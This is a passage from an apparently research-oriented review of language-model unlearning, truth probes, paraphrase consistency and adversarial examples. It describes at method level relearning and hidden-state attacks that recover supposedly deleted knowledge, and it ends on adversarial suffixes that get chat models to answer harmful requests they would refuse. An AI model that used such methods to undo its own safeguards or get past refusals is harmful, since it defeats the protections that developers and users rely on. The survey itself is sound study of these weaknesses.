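p⁽ℓ⁾ = softmax(U h⁽ℓ⁾)

The logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate layers into token probabilities, needs no training, so unlike a probe it cannot have learned the answer from labelled examples. Patil and colleagues often saw the deleted answer become probable in the middle layers and disappear by the last one. One of their attacks collected the most probable tokens from several layers, and another collected the tokens whose probability rose or fell most from one layer to the next. A third attack reworded the question and used only the model's ordinary output. Each attack counted as successful if the answer was among 20 candidates.

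| How the model was edited | Most probable tokens | Largest rises and falls | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| To give a meaningless answer | 36.8% | 37.7% | 29.0% |
| To make every next token equally likely, in intermediate layers as well as the output | 1.7% | 2.4% | 27.9% |

Allowing 20 candidates is reasonable when measuring security, because someone trying to find a phone number can try several. It is a generous test of knowledge, though, since a model that knew only that the answer was a country might well list Spain among 20 tokens. A single guess, taken from the largest rise or fall, was right 18% of the time, which is a better measure of what the model knew.

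The edit in the second row of the table removed nearly all trace of the answer from the logit lens, yet rewording the question recovered the answer as well as before. Failing to find an answer in the hidden states is therefore weak evidence that the model has forgotten it. Patil and colleagues also tried deleting the fact for several paraphrases at once. This disconnected the answer from those exact wordings, but new paraphrases still recovered it unless the edit was so aggressive that the model lost many other facts.

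### Retraining on some facts and testing others

The most common way to expose hidden knowledge is a relearning attack, in which the attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on a little of the forgotten material. If the model quickly regains its old accuracy, the knowledge was probably still there. But fine-tuning can also teach the model a fact it no longer had, so a correct answer about a fact in the fine-tuning data is very little evidence that the model had retained it.

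Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, solved this problem by splitting the facts. They first defined removal strictly. Suppose a model has unlearned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. The information is gone only if the weights would have been the same, apart from chance, had the true answer been 1949. In information-theoretic terms, the weights after unlearning and the answer have zero mutual information.

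Their test has four steps:

1. Choose a set of facts that cannot be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and divide it at random into T and V.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Fine-tune the model on T only.
4. Test it on V.

Learning when one event happened does not reveal when an unrelated one did. So if training on T restores accuracy on V, the answers must already have been in the model's weights, and the training only undid whatever was suppressing them. The researchers used 628 facts for T and 157 for V.

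They checked the assumption with randomly generated birthdays. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on V after training on T, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. To check that the test could detect hidden knowledge, they taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of those birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and the test brought it back to 83%.

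Deeb and Roger then applied three unlearning methods to facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining. One reversed the loss, one pushed the model's representations of the forgotten material in a random direction, and one trained the model on wrong answers. After training on T, the unlearned models' scores on V were at least 88% of the original model's score after the same training.

The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because a model can also score points by guessing. For instance, if the original model scored 80%, an unlearned model with that recovery rate would score 70.4%. Guessing would score 25%, so the unlearned model would have recovered about 83% of the original model's advantage over guessing. By either measure, these methods mostly hid what the model knew.

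When the model had learned the birthdays in fine-tuning just before the unlearning, recovery rates fell below 35% for two of the three methods. Facts added late may be easier to erase than facts learned in pretraining. This is a reason for caution about tests such as TOFU that train a model on invented facts and then try to remove them.

Failing to recover V would not prove that the facts were gone. Deeb and Roger point out that an unlearning method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, in which case training on some facts would not uncover the rest.

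### Why unlearning is so easy to undo

Later work suggests that changes unrelated to the forgotten facts can restore them. *KUDA* (2026) cites findings that forgotten material returned after fine-tuning on data the model was supposed to keep, or after storing the weights at lower precision. Rounding the weights cannot teach a model new facts, so the second finding is especially clear evidence that the knowledge had survived.

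One explanation is that unlearning can leave the model in a sharp minimum of the loss, where small changes to the weights are enough to reverse it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes work in which a standard unlearning method had this effect. A second explanation comes from *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which finds that the usual methods separate the representations of forgotten and retained material mainly along a few dominant directions, and that relearning easily reverses this. The paper's own method also changes minor directions, and those changes largely survived relearning. The two explanations are compatible, since one describes the weights and the other the vectors they produce.

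The survey also reports that, as a side effect of unlearning, words from the forgotten material trigger worse answers in some models, even when the question is harmless. There would be no reason to expect this from a model that had never learned the material.

### Starting again with fresh weights

If unlearning fails because the old weights still contain the knowledge, one remedy is to replace them. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* using distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher model.

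Researchers trained a small model on English and Korean, and a second, which they called the oracle, on English alone. They then trained two students to imitate the oracle, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students' outputs became almost identical to the oracle's, on Korean text as well as English. When the researchers then trained the oracle and both students on Korean, the student that started from the bilingual model learned it much faster than the other student, which took about as long as the oracle.

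The two students behaved alike before the retraining, so no test of their outputs on that material could have revealed the difference. The result also shows a limit of unlearning by adjusting outputs, since the bilingual model could still recover its Korean even after its outputs perfectly matched those of a model that didn't know the language.

A real developer has no oracle to imitate, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearning methods to suppress Korean in the bilingual model, then distilled the result into a model with random weights. The student relearned Korean far more slowly than its teacher, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the language. They found the same pattern when they suppressed multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

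Distilling into a new model takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried partly damaging the old weights before distillation. More damage made the model more resistant to relearning but also slower to repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computation. The gains were less clear on Gemma 2 2B, an existing pretrained model, where the method lowered general knowledge scores by 4.88 points on average and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled on too little text, only 0.015% as much as in pretraining.

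### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

Filtering facts out of the pretraining data avoids the need to make a model forget them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents related to potentially dangerous biology. The stricter of their two filters discarded any document with at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The models did as well on unrelated subjects as one trained on unfiltered data.

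The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens about the missing subject. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid one of these earlier safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models. The filtered models could still use information in the prompt, and could find an answer in a passage that contained it.

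The filtered models also provide a version of the control that Schwinn and colleagues' experiment lacked, and the results show that an attack can appear to recover knowledge that a model never had. O'Brien and colleagues optimised perturbations of the hidden layers to make the models answer correctly, then tested the perturbations on other questions. The filtered models' multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far, although these models had seen little of the relevant material. The attack failed when the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers suspect that the attack had encouraged the models to use general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

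### Does slow relearning mean that the knowledge is missing?

Lee et al. and O'Brien et al. both treat slow relearning as a sign of real removal. Rosati, Carbo et al. (2026) dispute this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They point out that different weights can compute exactly the same function. For example, multiplying every query in an attention head by a number c and dividing every key by c leaves their products, and so the model's outputs, unchanged. This changes how fast the model learns without changing its knowledge.

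A model with two weights, a and b, shows why models with the same output can respond differently to the same training step. Let the output be the product ab, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. A small training step of size η changes the output by about −ηg(a² + b²). With a = b = 1, the output is 1 and the factor in brackets is 2. With a = 8 and b = 1/8, the output is still 1, but the factor is just over 64, so the same step changes the output about 32 times as much.

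Rosati and colleagues rescaled O'Brien and colleagues' models in this way and trained them for 293 steps on questions about the filtered subject, holding out other questions. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
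| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

They conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on resistance to retraining, but the table does not support a claim that strong. The filtered model caught up on questions it was trained on, where memorising is enough, but remained six points behind on held-out questions. Three runs are too few to measure that gap precisely. The comparison also used a helpful rescaling for the filtered model but left the unfiltered one as released. A fairer comparison would let each model learn as fast as it can and run for more than 293 steps.

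The last row is stronger evidence against the usual interpretation. The unfiltered model had learned the subject in pretraining, yet a rescaling that removed no knowledge made it relearn more slowly than the filtered model. Slow relearning is therefore weak evidence that knowledge is missing. This objection does not affect Deeb and Roger's positive results, because rescaling could not make a model produce the dates of events that the attacker never mentioned.

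In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) give another reason to distinguish lacking knowledge from being slow to learn it. They removed medical text from the pretraining data and also repeatedly trained the model with a reversed loss during pretraining to suppress medical knowledge. To match an unfiltered model's predictions on medical papers, the resulting 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model with filtering alone. Because filtering had already left little medical knowledge to remove, the suppression probably mainly made the subject harder to learn.

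## Whether a model's sense of true and false survives a change of wording

Unlearning experiments test whether a fact is still in a model's weights. Researchers have also studied whether a model that has a fact can still classify it as true when the wording changes. They first examined models' answers, and later trained probes to separate true statements from false ones.

### Negation and misleading words

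LAMA is a collection of facts written as sentences with a blank, such as "The theory of relativity was developed by ___". A model pretrained to fill in blanks can complete these without further training. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) inserted "not" into the sentences and compared the answers with and without it. A word that makes one version true should make the other false, so the answers ought to differ.

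BERT-Large completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". In the largest group of facts, its first choice was the same for 45% of the pairs of original and negated sentences, and its rankings of all possible answers to the two sentences had an average correlation of 0.85. Adding "not" sometimes raised the probability of the original answer, even though that answer was now wrong. "Plato" had a probability of about 22% in "Platonism is named after ___" and about 79% in "Platonism is not named after ___".

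The test itself partly causes these errors. BERT learned to predict likely words rather than true ones, it cannot leave a blank empty, and almost any word would make "Platonism is not named after ___" true. Kassner and Schütze therefore also trained a new BERT on artificial text with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. The text described 200 subjects using ten pairs of opposite adjectives, but for some subjects it included only the positive or only the negative sentences. If it said a subject was good, the model should have been able to infer that the subject was not bad. The model correctly completed about 90% of the training sentences but only 20% of the sentences left out.

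When Kassner and Schütze instead fine-tuned BERT to label such sentences as true or false, it labelled every new sentence correctly. BERT can therefore learn how "not" affects truth in text this simple, but it did not learn this from being trained to fill in blanks.

In a second test, they put a misleading word in front of the sentence. They used only facts that BERT-Large had answered correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%. These are the results for the largest group of facts:

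| Word placed in front | Example | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | "Dinosaurs? Munich is located in ___." | 22 |
| Correct answer to a similar question | "Somalia? Munich is located in ___." | 48 |
| Wrong answer that BERT had already ranked highly | "Prussia? Munich is located in ___." | 60 |
| The same, with 20 neutral sentences in between | "Prussia? … Munich is located in ___." | 41 |

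Kassner and Schütze suggest that BERT may mainly match the current text to similar sentences instead of recalling facts. Most of their published examples also fit a milder explanation, that BERT still has the correct association but the misleading word outweighs it. The correct word remained among BERT's top three choices in seven of the eight examples. With "Talk?" in front of a sentence about what birds can do, for instance, BERT's first choice was "talk", but "fly" came second.

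### The same fact in different words

Paraphrases are a fairer test than negations because the correct answer stays the same. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), Elazar, Kassner and colleagues collected 328 sentence patterns, such as "X premiered on Y" and "X originally aired on Y", for 38 relations. They restricted the models to plausible answers for each relation. Annotators checked 156 paraphrases and accepted 95.5% as having the same meaning as the original.

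For each fact, Elazar and colleagues compared the model's answers to every pair of patterns. If a fact has four patterns and the model gives the same answer to three of them, three of the six pairs agree, so consistency is 50%. BERT-Large averaged 61.1%. For Adriaan Pauw, a Dutch statesman, it correctly completed "was born in" with Amsterdam but completed "is native to" with Madagascar. "Native to" often describes plants and animals, which may explain the second answer.

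BERT-Large's accuracy was 48.1% with the standard pattern. It answered 65.7% of facts correctly with at least one pattern, but only 29.5% with every pattern. The 65.7% figure overstates its knowledge, because there were more than eight patterns per relation on average and some correct answers would be lucky. The 29.5% figure is only about six points better than always giving the most common answer for the relation, which scored 23.1%.

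The researchers also examined BERT's last-layer representations at the blank. These clustered mainly by sentence pattern rather than by subject, so "The capital of Wales is ___" was closer to the same sentence about another country than to "Wales's capital, ___". The clustering had almost no correlation with how consistent BERT's answers were. For example, representations of capitals clustered by pattern even though BERT answered those questions very consistently. Two representations can therefore differ greatly without changing the answer.

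Further training that rewarded matching predictions on three relations raised the smaller BERT's consistency on other relations from 58.2% to 64.0%, but did not help the model answer reworded SQuAD questions.

*Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) found that models were considerably less consistent across paraphrases in other languages than in English. The paraphrases in other languages were machine-translated, and people reviewed only 11 of the 45 languages, so translation errors may account for some of the gap. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found that among newer text-generating models, larger ones answer related questions consistently more often. Smaller ones remain sensitive to paraphrases. In *Hallucination-R1* (2026), the paraphrases that caused Qwen2.5-3B to fail were similar in length and grammatical complexity to those that did not, so neither factor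 explains the failures.

### Probes for truth

We cannot tell from a wrong answer whether a model's representations distinguish true statements from false ones. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network, called a probe, to detect this distinction directly in the representations. They trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) explains that this split kept the probe from succeeding by learning about a single subject. Despite the 2023 paper's title, the labels marked whether each statement was true in the world, not whether the model was lying.

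Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in the same year that a single direction separates true from false statements and carries over to other datasets, including negated statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether wording alone could produce this result. A classifier given only the words of each statement was close to chance on most of the datasets. The probes, which use hidden states, transferred substantially better, so simple word cues don't account for their success.

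Researchers usually evaluate these probes by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every pair the wrong way round gives 0.

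Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that probes of this kind fail to generalise in basic ways. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's probe did not work on negated versions of its training statements. Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that even if language models have beliefs, such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons. For instance, a probe trained on well-known facts and obvious falsehoods could learn to detect whether a claim is widely repeated rather than whether it is true.

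Negation shows how a probe can learn the wrong property. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The product tp then records whether the statement would be true without "not". "Paris is not in France" is false (t = −1) and negated (p = −1), so tp = 1. Suppose a probe's score is

at + b(tp)

where a and b are positive. For plain statements, p = 1 and the score is (a + b)t, so the probe works perfectly. For negated statements, the score is (a − b)t. If b is greater than a, the probe ranks every negated statement the wrong way round.

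*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on plain statements were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near zero, while probes from the middle layers worked well. The early layers therefore seem to represent mainly whether the subject and the claim belong together, as BERT's answers about birds did, and later layers take "not" into account.

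### Testing the representations on altered text

A probe may fail on new wording simply because it learned an unsuitable direction. To test whether the representations themselves become less informative, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained a new probe on each altered version of a dataset and tested it on other statements altered in the same way. If the model had encoded truth in a different direction for misspelled text, the new probe could have found it. A low score is therefore evidence that true and false statements have become harder to tell apart in the representations, not just that the direction separating them has changed.

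They tested ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four datasets. True-False, from Azaria and Mitchell, contains simple statements about subjects such as cities and animals. MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA consist of questions, which the researchers paired with right or wrong answers. They made five kinds of change:

- **Typos:** one to five random character edits.
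- **Punctuation noise:** a stray symbol every 5 to 25 characters.
- **Negation:** "not" added, which reverses whether the statement is true.
- **Unusual word order:** sentences in the style of the film character Yoda, such as "Much to learn, you still have."
- **Translation:** machine translation into French or Spanish.

They measured truth in three ways. A linear probe and a non-linear probe both received the representation of the statement's last token. The third method, P(True), asks the model whether the statement is (A) correct or (B) incorrect, after six worked examples, and calculates

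P(True) = p(A) / [p(A) + p(B)]

If the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, P(True) is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. This method measures what the model can use in an answer, whereas the probes measure what they can decode from its internal representations.

Haller and colleagues used perplexity to estimate how unlike the training data each altered text was. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, each given the tokens before it,

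perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the text's perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If an odd spelling lowers the last probability to 1/512, the product is 1/4,096 and the perplexity is 16. As a check, the researchers searched OLMo's public training data and found that versions of the True-False statements with higher perplexity tended to contain word sequences rarer in that data (a correlation of −0.69).

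For each model, dataset and method, they then plotted AUC against average perplexity across all the altered versions and fitted a straight line. Its slope, β, is their measure of robustness. A slope of zero means AUC does not change as the text becomes less familiar, and a steep negative slope means it falls quickly.

### What happened to the scores

On the original True-False statements, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. The scores fell as perplexity rose. The table gives the True-False slopes for some of the models.

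| Model | Non-linear probe | Linear probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.49 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −0.98 | −0.37 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −1.37 | −0.84 | −0.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.08 |

The largest model was the least robust on the non-linear probe, but P(True) was somewhat more robust in larger Llama models. Size alone does not explain the 70B model's steep slope, since the much smaller OLMo 7B had almost the same slope.

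The effect also depended on the kind of change. For typos, punctuation noise and unusual word order, the non-linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B lost accuracy roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity. Translation reduced accuracy more, without measurably raising perplexity. Negation affected neither perplexity nor the probes, although it lowered the AUC of P(True).

On MMLU, the non-linear probe had a negative slope for all 57 topics. The paper gives two overall slopes for this probe on Llama 3.1 8B, −1.76 for a selection of 11 topics and −0.53 for what appears to be all 57. The 11 include three history topics with long questions and slopes of about −2. The choice of topics explains only part of the gap, because the individual topic slopes average −1.06 for the 11 and −0.79 for all 57. Neither overall slope is a good summary of how the model handles MMLU.

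The representation was no more robust on questions the model answered correctly. On those MMLU questions, the probe's AUC started higher, but its slope was steeper, at −0.67 compared with −0.53 for the full set.

### Do falling scores show shallow knowledge?

Haller and colleagues conclude that language models learn shallow representations of knowledge that depend on superficial resemblance to their training data. Scores fell across many models and datasets, both for probes and for the models' own answers, so the effect is probably not due to one method. Several other explanations could still account for much of the drop.

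Some of the changes destroy information. A single typo can turn "Iran" into "Iraq", and five random edits to a short statement may leave a careful reader unsure what it claimed. Machine translation can also introduce errors. No model can recover a fact that is no longer in the text, so a comparison with human readers is needed to show how much of the decline is the model's failure. The tests also include few ordinary paraphrases, because the researchers considered them too difficult to generate reliably.

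The researchers may have probed the wrong layers or the wrong token. For most of the models, they tested layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, the eighth from the end and the last. These cover the upper half of Llama 3.1 8B well, since it has 32 layers, but the 70B model has 80, so more than forty layers in the middle went untested. The researchers also chose the best layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones. If a model needs extra layers to interpret misspelled words, truth might become readable only in a later layer. It might also be readable at another token, just as the signals for harm and refusal appear at different positions in a chat prompt.

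The probes were small and trained briefly. Noisy text makes representations more varied, so a probe may need more examples to find the same distinction between true and false. A lower AUC after a fixed amount of training can mean that the distinction is still present but harder to extract.

The results for the 70B model support this view. On all four datasets, P(True) declined much more slowly than either probe on the same texts, with the same perplexities. On MMLU, for example, its slope was −0.92, compared with −3.35 for the linear probe and −5.30 for the non-linear one. The model could not have kept answering correctly if its representations had lost the difference between true and false, so the probes must have missed information that the model could still use. The only other explanation would be that P(True) started with a much lower AUC and so had less room to fall.

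Smaller Llama models show the opposite pattern, with P(True) performance falling faster than probe performance. Some of the information the probes could decode was not reflected in these models' answers.

The slope itself is also hard to compare between models. Suppose two models' AUC falls from 0.98 to 0.80 on the same altered text, while average perplexity rises from 10 to 30 for one model and from 10 to 100 for the other. The slopes are −0.009 and −0.002, although AUC fell by the same amount in both models. A model could therefore look less robust just because it predicts odd text well. The paper describes its slopes as standardised, which might have removed this problem, but many are steeper than −1, which would be impossible if both variables had been standardised within each comparison.

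Long questions raise the same difficulty, since a few typos barely change the average perplexity of a 240-word text. This may partly explain why history looks so fragile. A flat slope can also mislead. Haller and colleagues left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes because its AUC was only 0.59 on the original statements and so had little room to fall. The linear probe's slope for Gemma 3 4B was zero on all four datasets, which could mean very robust representations, very high perplexities, or a probe that never learned the task.

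The negation result is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears. Each new probe was trained only on negated statements, where tp is always the opposite of t. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting whether the subject and the claim belong together and then reversing its output, even if "not" had no effect on the model. P(True) has no training step, so it cannot learn this reversal, and its AUC did fall.

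Reduced resemblance to the training data is only one possible cause of the decline. Adding typos both raises perplexity and removes information, so the correlation with perplexity doesn't show how much each contributes. Translation lowered the scores without raising perplexity, and MMLU topics with lower perplexity were not consistently more robust.

### Later tests of truth probes

No one seems to have directly replicated Haller and colleagues' experiment, but several studies from 2026 bear on it. Their results depend heavily on how much of the wording changes.

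*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) used five models fine-tuned to give wrong answers. A direction that separated honest from dishonest responses almost perfectly on the original questions had an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrased ones. This held for paraphrases that replaced words, changed the structure, or came from translating the question into another language and back. The direction clearly depended on the original wording, but the study did not train new directions on the paraphrases, so the representations may have encoded honesty in another direction.

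*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a much better result. A probe trained to recognise correct answers had an AUC of 0.926 on reworded answers to questions it had not seen. The rewording only added an opening such as "To be precise" or "Simply put" before an otherwise unchanged answer. The result shows that the probe was not detecting a particular format, but these additions change an answer much less than a real paraphrase would.

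A fixed probe and a newly trained one measure different things, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends reporting both before concluding that a representation has changed. Haller and colleagues report only newly trained probes, so their results cannot show how much the direction separating true from false moved when a new probe could still tell them apart.

Even a probe that stays accurate when statements are reworded may detect a feature that has little effect on the model's output. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), intervening on truth directions changed the models' confidence but did not reliably change their predictions. Probes may also be detecting something other than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, rather than whether the result is true.

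### Consistency in the best current models

The models in these probing experiments are far weaker than the best current ones. Outside researchers can't access the best models' internal representations, but they can test whether small changes to a question affect whether those models answer correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy. Within a group, the names, order of clauses or details of a picture change, and the correct answer may change too, but the task remains the same. The paper tests each of 18 models six times on every question.

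The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers. On this measure the five models averaged 86%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%.

A fall of this kind comes partly from requiring many correct answers at once. A model with a 3% chance of error on every attempt would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. They cluster much less within groups of four questions. Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8% chance of answering the same question correctly four times. If the questions in a group were unrelated, it would therefore pass all four 77.4% of the time (0.938⁴). Its actual score for groups was only slightly higher, at 80.5%, so failing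 one question was only a weak sign that the model would fail the other three.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that the models rarely lack the underlying ability. They note that the best models solved almost every group at least once, but this test is lenient, since one correct answer in 16 is enough. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts.

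Different models also tended to fail the same version of a question within a group. In one group, 15 of the 18 models did. Some versions must therefore be harder than others, even if people would not notice, so inconsistency within a group is not always a reaction to irrelevant details.

Most of the errors have little to do with wording. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, often because a model miscounted objects or misjudged a position in a picture. On groups without pictures, the nine highest-ranked models scored between 83% and 97% on the 16-answer measure. These scores do not estimate how reliable the models are on everyday questions, because the researchers selected questions that earlier models sometimes got wrong. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but the researchers did not test them on the other versions or on repeated attempts,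 so there is no comparable human score.

About 8% of the wrong answers were cases of overstability, in which a model accepted a false premise or gave the standard solution to a well-known puzzle even though a crucial detail had changed.

Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high helped it much more with text and symbols than with pictures. Kelly and colleagues found that its score on mathematical and rule-following tasks rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, while its score on visual tasks rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. The weights were the same at both settings, so most of the model's failures on the mathematical tasks at low effort came from not using what it had learned.

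## Experiments on why attacks work: fragile features and shared directions

Experiments with particular attacks can show where a model fails, but not why such failures are so common. Research on image classifiers and small artificial networks suggests two general explanations. One is that models learn patterns that do predict the right answer but that an attacker can easily reverse. The other is that models store so much information in so few dimensions that unrelated pieces interfere with each other. Both could be true, and the evidence for each is stronger for images than for text.

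### Training a classifier on mislabelled pictures

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any number that can be calculated from an input, rescaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. Let y be 1 for pictures of cats and −1 for pictures of dogs. A feature f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to every picture:

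average of [ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

Suppose one feature measures the shape of the ears and another measures a faint texture, and each equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If a permitted change can shift the shape feature by only 0.3, y·f never falls below 0.7, so the feature is robust. If the same change can shift the texture feature by 3, y·f can fall to −2. The texture predicts the label perfectly in ordinary pictures, but an attacker can reverse its sign. Ordinary training rewards a classifier equally for using either feature.

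To test whether real classifiers use such fragile features, Ilyas and colleagues did the following:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.
2. For each training picture, they chose a target class and changed the pixels slightly until the classifier assigned the picture to that class. People could hardly see the difference.
3. They relabelled the picture with the target class, so the label now looked wrong.
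4. They trained a new classifier on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

They chose each target class at random in one version of the experiment and by a fixed rule in another, which might assign the target class "cat" to every dog image. They repeated the experiment on a subset of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures |
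|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered and relabelled at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered and relabelled by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the stricter test because every picture labelled "cat" visibly shows a dog. A classifier that learned only from the visible animal would call ordinary dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. The trained classifier scored 43.7%, so it must have learned from the tiny alterations, which must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of cats.

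Ilyas and colleagues conclude that attacks can work by changing features that are predictive but that people do not use. This would also explain why attacks made against one model can fool another, since separately trained models can learn the same fragile features from similar data. In support, they found that attacks made against one classifier most often fooled the network designs that learned best from that classifier's altered pictures.

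### Replies to the experiment

An attack might also slightly strengthen visible features, for example by making a dog look a little more like a cat. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this by training a linear classifier on the altered pictures, using only features that small changes provably could not reverse. After training on the randomly relabelled set, the classifier scored 23.5% on ordinary pictures. Goh compares this with 88%, but that is the ImageNet score. The CIFAR-10 score is 63.3%, so robust features account for at least a quarter of the improvement over guessing. After training on the set with the fixed rule, the classifier scored only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so this objection does not affect the stricter test.

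*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some attacks contain no useful features. Nakkiran added a second objective to the standard gradient attack, which was to keep ten other classifiers recognising the original class. The resulting alterations fooled the target classifier almost as often as the standard attack did, but hardly ever fooled a newly trained one. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, moving every label to the next class.

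| Attack | Success on the target classifier | Success on a new classifier | Accuracy on ordinary pictures after training on the altered ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Modified so as not to transfer | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

How much a classifier learns from the fragile features depends on the attack. A classifier trained on the modified attacks learned only to give the visible animals their wrong labels. Even with the standard attack, the new classifier agreed with the shifted labels more often (40.4%) than with the correct ones (23.7%). When Nakkiran limited the total length of the change instead of the change to each pixel, it agreed with the correct labels more often (33.2%) than with the shifted ones (27.3%).

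Nakkiran also constructed a task with no fragile features, in which a classifier had to tell almost entirely white pictures from almost entirely black ones. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. But 10% of the training labels were wrong, and a large network that had learned to fit nearly all the labels failed after changes of 0.01. It failed because it had memorised the errors, not because it relied on any predictive pattern.

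In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original researchers replied that they had never claimed fragile features cause every attack. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's attacks did not transfer and that a new classifier learned nothing useful from them, which strengthens the link between transfer and shared features. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) makes a related general distinction between whether a failure exists close to an input and whether a particular attack can reach it.

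*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) instead objects that Ilyas and colleagues tested the usefulness of features only in classifiers trained on labels. It proposes that a feature should count as truly useful only if it also helps models trained in other ways, and it concludes that the fragile features are not real features.

### Do adversarial suffixes carry features?

The closest experiment on text concerns suffixes that make chat models answer requests they would normally refuse. In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) suggested that these apparently meaningless strings may represent features to the model, much as the altered pixels did.

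They began with a harmless feature, the style of an answer. They took 1,000 harmless prompts and had Llama 2 7B Chat answer some as poems and others as lists of points. For each style, they optimised one suffix that made the model reproduce those answers. They built the suffixes both from ordinary tokens and from free embedding vectors, then added them to new harmless prompts and to 520 harmful requests. These are the results for Llama 2:

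| Style and type of suffix | Harmless prompts answered in that style | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Poem, tokens | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| Poem, embeddings | 94.2% | 3.8% |
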